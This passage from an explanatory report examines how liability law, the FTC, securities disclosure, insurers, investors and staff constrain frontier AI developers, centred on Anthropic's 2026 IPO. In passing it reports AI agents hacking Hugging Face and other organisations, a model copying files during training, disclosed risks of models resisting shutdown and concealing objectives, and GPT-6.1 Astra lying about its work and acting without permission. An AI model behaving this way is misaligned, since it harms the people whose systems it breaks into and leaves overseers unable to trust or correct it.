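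Some nonprofit organisations have tried to sue over the danger itself, claiming that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. In federal court, having to show a concrete injury would be a serious obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending," which is hard to show for a disaster that may never happen.

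The agents that attacked Hugging Face entered its systems, but a suit against OpenAI could still be difficult. The federal anti-hacking law requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach. AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026, would at least prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously.

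If Hugging Face won, it would recover what the attack had cost it, perhaps a few million dollars. The same weakness could have let agents into a hospital or a power company, but ordinary damages cover only the harm that happened, so the developer would pay very little.

### A precaution worth taking that a company would reject

The judgment-proof problem remains even if courts work perfectly and every victim sues. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss to society of $5 billion. A $2 billion precaution that removes the danger is worth taking, because it saves a net $3 billion on average.

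The developer, however, can lose no more than the company is worth. If that is $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A company that cared only about money would take the risk rather than spend $2 billion to avoid that loss. Florida's complaint put OpenAI's value above $850 billion, so $1 trillion is not an unusually low value for a developer.

Shavell's remedy when some victims don't sue is to multiply the damages, but that doesn't help here because a court can't collect the other $4 trillion. A disaster that killed enough people might also leave no working court.

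A rule requiring the $2 billion precaution would work whatever the company was worth, provided that officials knew about the danger and the precaution. Executives may also care about more than money, and few people would knowingly risk a catastrophe to save $1 billion. But a competitive company can persuade itself that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and at those odds the precaution would not be worth its cost even to society.

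### Punitive damages for small accidents

Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for the danger of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would allow them without either if a model caused an ordinary injury in a way that could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

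Suppose the model in the example also has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a small accident through the same underlying fault. The developer's expected liability is $4 billion too low. An award of $200 billion after the small accident would close that gap, since a 1 in 50 chance of paying $200 billion adds $4 billion to the expected liability. The company could pay that much. If the $2 billion precaution prevented both kinds of accident, it would now save the company $5 billion on average.

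The method depends on small accidents being much more common than disasters. If the chance of a small accident were only 1 in 500, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which the company again could not pay. A developer might also escape the punitive damages with a cheap fix that prevented the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely.

Constitutional limits on punitive damages are another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be lawful. If the victim in the example lost $20 million, a $200 billion award would be 10,000 times the compensation. Supporters can point to *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court also considered the harm that the defendant's conduct could have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from punishing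 a company for injuries to people outside the case, who would include nearly all of a catastrophe's potential victims.

Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of 100 or more, and the size of the award would depend on the estimate jurors chose. A rough estimate may still be better than counting the danger as zero, as courts do when they award ordinary damages. But because companies could not predict the award, some might quietly settle with the first victim for a large sum, leaving regulators with no information from the case.

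Weil wants developers to carry insurance before they deploy a model, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer and to charge less for better precautions. It would inspect and set prices before any harm occurred, which lawsuits alone can't achieve.

The American property and casualty insurance industry has a financial cushion of only about $1 trillion, so nobody could insure a $5 trillion disaster in full. Nuclear operators avoid this problem only because the Price-Anderson Act caps their liability. Some insurers already exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. A strict insurance requirement could therefore work as a ban on the most dangerous models, and insurers would decide which ones. Supporters may welcome that, since a model that nobody will insure may be too dangerous to sell. But a requirement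 that began at deployment would miss internal use, and Congress would have to apply it to training as well to cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

### Developers that work for the government

A developer may have a further defence when it supplies the military. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

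- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment matched them
- the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not

The reasoning is that the military should be free to accept a risk in return for better performance, and that contractors would otherwise pass the cost of lawsuits on to taxpayers. The third condition also gives the company a reason to disclose what it knows, which is useful when the product is an AI system.

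The first condition is hard for frontier developers to meet. Officials can approve an engineer's drawing of a hatch, but nobody can write precise specifications for how a model will behave in every situation. The defence is also weaker if the government bought a standard commercial product. It would be stronger if the Pentagon had helped design the model, for example by specifying which safeguards to remove.

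Testing before release shouldn't give a developer this protection. When CAISSI examines a model, or the NSA decides that it is a covered frontier model, the agency isn't ordering the model or approving its design. A developer could still tell a jury that officials saw the model and didn't object, as evidence that it took reasonable care.

### Proposals to widen or narrow liability

Several bills would settle by statute questions that courts are now deciding case by case. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model. Strict liability would help in a case like Suzanne Adams's, where the plaintiff otherwise has to prove that OpenAI owed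 Adams a duty.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would narrow liability. It would protect developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publish information about how the models work and where they fail. This protection makes sense when a doctor can check a diagnosis, but less sense when neither the doctor nor the developer could see the fault, because the victim would have nobody to sue.

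The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, though the company can try to disprove the presumption. These rules address the causation problem in the American suits, but only people who have already suffered harm can use them.

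### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC is a public body with formal powers, but it is applying a general consumer law that Congress did not write for AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, Axios reported. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs its models.

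The FTC can demand documents before it files a case, while a private claimant normally has to sue first. It also doesn't need to show that anyone has been harmed, because a practice can be unfair if it is "likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. A company that sold AI agents it knew were prone to hack people could break the law before the agents hacked anyone.

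Consumer protection law is less suited to a fault inside the company. A training run is not a sale, and the FTC would have to show that the fault was likely to injure consumers or that the company had misled them about it. Developers also have no standing duty to report to the FTC, and its investigation began only after the summer's incidents had started to become public.

If a company refuses a subpoena, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek an order that lasts 20 years and includes regular outside assessments, with heavy fines for later violations. The order has to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order to maintain a "reasonable" security programme because it did not tell the company what to do. An order to develop AI "safely" would probably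 fail for the same reason.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has occasionally made companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to destroy facial-recognition models built with customers' pictures without proper consent. A settlement with a frontier developer could in theory require the same, but the company would have much more to lose and so a strong reason to contest it. The FTC has also been slow. It sent OpenAI a long demand for information about ChatGPT in July 2023 and had not brought a case by the end of 2025.

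## Investors, customers and insurers: the case of Anthropic's stock offering

On 10 November 2026, in the paperwork for its initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, had needed subpoenas to get information from the company. Trading began nine days after the disclosure. The offering raised $81 billion, the most ever, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

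### What securities law makes a company disclose

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement must include the main risks of the investment and must not misstate or leave out any material fact. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

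The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and the size of its effect. A 2% chance that a $1 trillion company will lose half its value is an expected loss of $10 billion, which few investors would ignore.

If a registration statement is materially misleading, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The company could in theory have to repay up to the whole offering price, although it is not liable for losses with other causes. For Anthropic the maximum is around $81 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

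The SEC checks whether a company has disclosed its risks, not whether its products are safe. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the commission has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. A company that admits its models are dangerous and describes the danger accurately has done what securities law requires.

Once listed, a company must publish quarterly and annual reports and announce some events within four business days, including any cybersecurity incident it has determined to be material. In the earlier example of a model copying files during training, the company would have to ask whether the fault mattered to shareholders. A fault that staff contained in an afternoon, at no cost, probably would not, even if it alarmed the engineer who found it. If the company did announce the fault, competitors and hackers would also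 learn of it, whereas a safety authority could receive the technical details in confidence and ask for the logs.

### The warnings to investors

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words about risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

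Anthropic warned investors that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It said highly autonomous systems could do large-scale harm without human involvement because of misalignment or "self-preserving behaviors," which include resisting shutdown. The company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline." The models also do a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect misalignment.

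Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was still playing down the danger. Its warnings are extreme compared with those in other prospectuses, but they look mild next to the estimate by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity. Securities lawyers have no settled way to describe such a risk. The State of AI, a news site, pointed out that the rules on risk factors are based on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial.

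Anthropic also gave investors reasons to want new models quickly. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Amodei has meanwhile called for a legal speed limit on that process.

Anthropic's financial obligations add to the pressure. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would need about 13 years of revenue to cover these commitments, so it has to keep growing, which it does by selling better models.

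### A safety threshold disclosed in a prospectus

The threshold that Anthropic met in November comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's wording changed over two weeks.

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
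| 2 November | It had already missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Under the policy, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in its pace of progress, to two years' normal progress in one, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic based its decision on an expected doubling, and did not think that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold.

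On 2 November, Anthropic replaced a warning that it might miss something with an admission that it had. The change shows securities law at its most useful. In a 2023 case against Facebook, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic's lawyers may or may not have had that case in mind.

Anthropic's safety publications had been less revealing. The public version of its August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2." The evaluator METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. The published wording was accurate but did not show how close the company was to the threshold. METR thought the company might already have crossed it by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that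 view.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. Anthropic removed some of the evidence from METR's published assessment, including forecasts for future models, because it could help competitors. Investors therefore learned the conclusion but couldn't check it. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so anyone who didn't read amended share prospectuses could easily have missed the estimate.

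Meeting the threshold gave no outside authority any power over Anthropic. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical development work, search for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and submit its risk reports to external review. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and released three new versions between late April and early July 2026.

### Who could make Anthropic slow down

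Ordinary shareholders could not, even if they all agreed. Anthropic has five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few matters only |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
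| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. It carries no right to profits, so its voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company the founders own. Fortune reported in October that they keep this control until the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company," so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors.

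The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to an internal safety authority. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company and to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. If they thought a training run was too dangerous, they could replace most of the board with directors who would stop it. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he considers it better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

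Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty helps directors who want to delay a profitable model, because a shareholder would find it hard to sue them for putting safety first. It does much less to force reluctant directors to act. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so someone injured by a model could not sue on this ground. In a listed company, shareholders who sue need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares.

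Investors can still sell their shares, and a falling price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and to pay staff in stock. But Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand even before the offering, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could ignore a falling price for some time, though probably not for as long as its computing commitments last.

### OpenAI's cancelled model and postponed offering

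Companies sometimes hold back a model without a government order. In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

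Market pressure may well have contributed, because customers would notice these faults and do not want an agent that lies about its work or touches systems it was told to leave alone. But OpenAI was also facing lawsuits, state investigations and questions from the EU after the attack on Hugging Face. Jain gave safety as the reason, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive mattered.

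The cancellation also set OpenAI back only modestly, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Cancelling a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one.

OpenAI has also postponed its stock offering. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down within a day of his making it. OpenAI had filed draft papers for an offering by June, but by late October Parekh expected it to go public only in 2027. A company that isn't about to sell shares has less need to impress investors with a new model every few months, so waiting could make restraint easier. But companies also postpone offerings because of poor results or pending lawsuits, and a later offering does not slow a training run. The public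 must also wait longer for a prospectus like Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company would use the time to improve alignment and the security of its weights, and that it moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

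There is little sign that investors or customers forced the delay. The announcement came 11 days after the shares began trading, when the company had plenty of cash and its founders had secure control. If anything, Anthropic was able to wait because shareholders had so little power to object. A company that depended on its shareholders' approval might have found it harder to wait.

The delay may also do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would put them off by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research, which accounts for most of the work that leads to more capable models.

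Lifland was more hopeful about a second measure. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He estimated that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both results use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI will speed up its own development, so they are not independent. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

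These forecasts are uncertain, and safety work can be worthwhile even if it barely delays the next model. For example, 100 extra people might spend six weeks fixing a weakness that would have let a thief copy the weights. But Amodei has argued for gaining "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive, and neither measure comes close to providing that much time.

### Customers who left, and why

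In the best-documented loss of a customer, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for a safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy nothing.

Customers who left because a model was dangerous are much harder to find. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, yet its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much in total. Some of them may have left, but the increased spending by the rest more than replaced the lost revenue.

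Growth had been much faster in the second quarter, at about 144%. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to customers' opinions of Anthropic's recent models compared with OpenAI's, and also mentioned concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Customers evidently switch when a rival's product is better. The quarter ended before Anthropic disclosed its model's false police tip and visa applications in October, so these figures don't reflect customers' reactions to those incidents. No public figures separate customers who left over safety from those who left over price or quality.

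### Pressure from staff

Employees have more influence than most customers, because few people can train a frontier model and every developer wants to hire them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few did so, he writes, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes the effect is strong, but he gives no numbers and has an obvious interest in the claim. He also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom.

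In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the danger of automating AI research. They wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow," and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. They did not threaten to resign or ask their employers to stop. Although they have the most bargaining power in the industry, they evidently did not believe that pressure on their own employers would be enough.

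### How investors reacted

Warnings of human extinction did not deter enough investors to keep Anthropic's stock offering from setting a record. Investors might have paid even more for the shares without those warnings, but there is no way to know.

The shares briefly fell below the $83 offer price in late November. On the morning of Amodei's announcement they rose about 8%, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report that Parekh relayed. This is some evidence against the common fear that shareholders will punish a company for slowing down. Investors may have thought that better security would protect the business, or that six weeks would make no difference to profits. But Amodei announced several things in the same essay, so one morning's trading cannot show which of them investors liked.

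Anthropic was still private during the summer's incidents, and OpenAI still is, so neither had a public share price that could fall when an incident was disclosed. Google and Meta are listed, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so their share prices would show only the largest reactions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because of its public-benefit status, which includes a promise to consider people other than shareholders.

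### What insurers cover and what they exclude

So far, insurers have responded to AI mainly by limiting what they cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

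A developer can infer from an exclusion that insurers are worried, but an exclusion doesn't reward better monitoring or a more secure test environment. Insurers could reward these with discounts if they covered the risk. Since 2025 the Canadian company Armilla has sold cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, and it assesses each tool first. Insurers can cover a customer-service chatbot this way because they can measure how often it gives wrong answers and spread the cost of many small claims. They have no record of past claims from which to price the risk of a model escaping during training.

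Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but not much compared with the possible harm. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million of private insurance that each large nuclear plant must buy. Anthropic told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

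Developers do not publish their premiums or the conditions insurers attach, so outsiders can't tell whether any insurer has made a frontier developer change how it trains or tests a model. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because insurance resembles inspection more than other forms of market pressure do.

### The harm that a share price leaves out

Markets have some advantages over regulators. A share price can fall as soon as investors expect trouble, before anyone has been harmed. Customers in every country can leave a careless company without waiting for a new law. Securities law also gets companies to disclose things they would rather not publish, and Anthropic's three filings revealed more about its approach to the threshold than its public risk report had. When a fault makes a product worse for its buyers, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, the company has good commercial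 reasons to fix it.

Investors count harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company will pay for it. Large investment funds are a partial exception because they own shares in many companies. If a fund had 1% of its money in Anthropic and 99% in other companies, a precaution that cut Anthropic's value by 5% would cost the fund 0.05% of its money. If the same precaution protected the other companies from an expected loss of 0.1%, the fund would gain almost twice what it gave up. Such a fund should want Anthropic to be more careful than Anthropic's own profits justify. But it could not outvote Anthropic's founders, and even a fund that owned part of every company would have no financial reason to count deaths that did not affect its investments.
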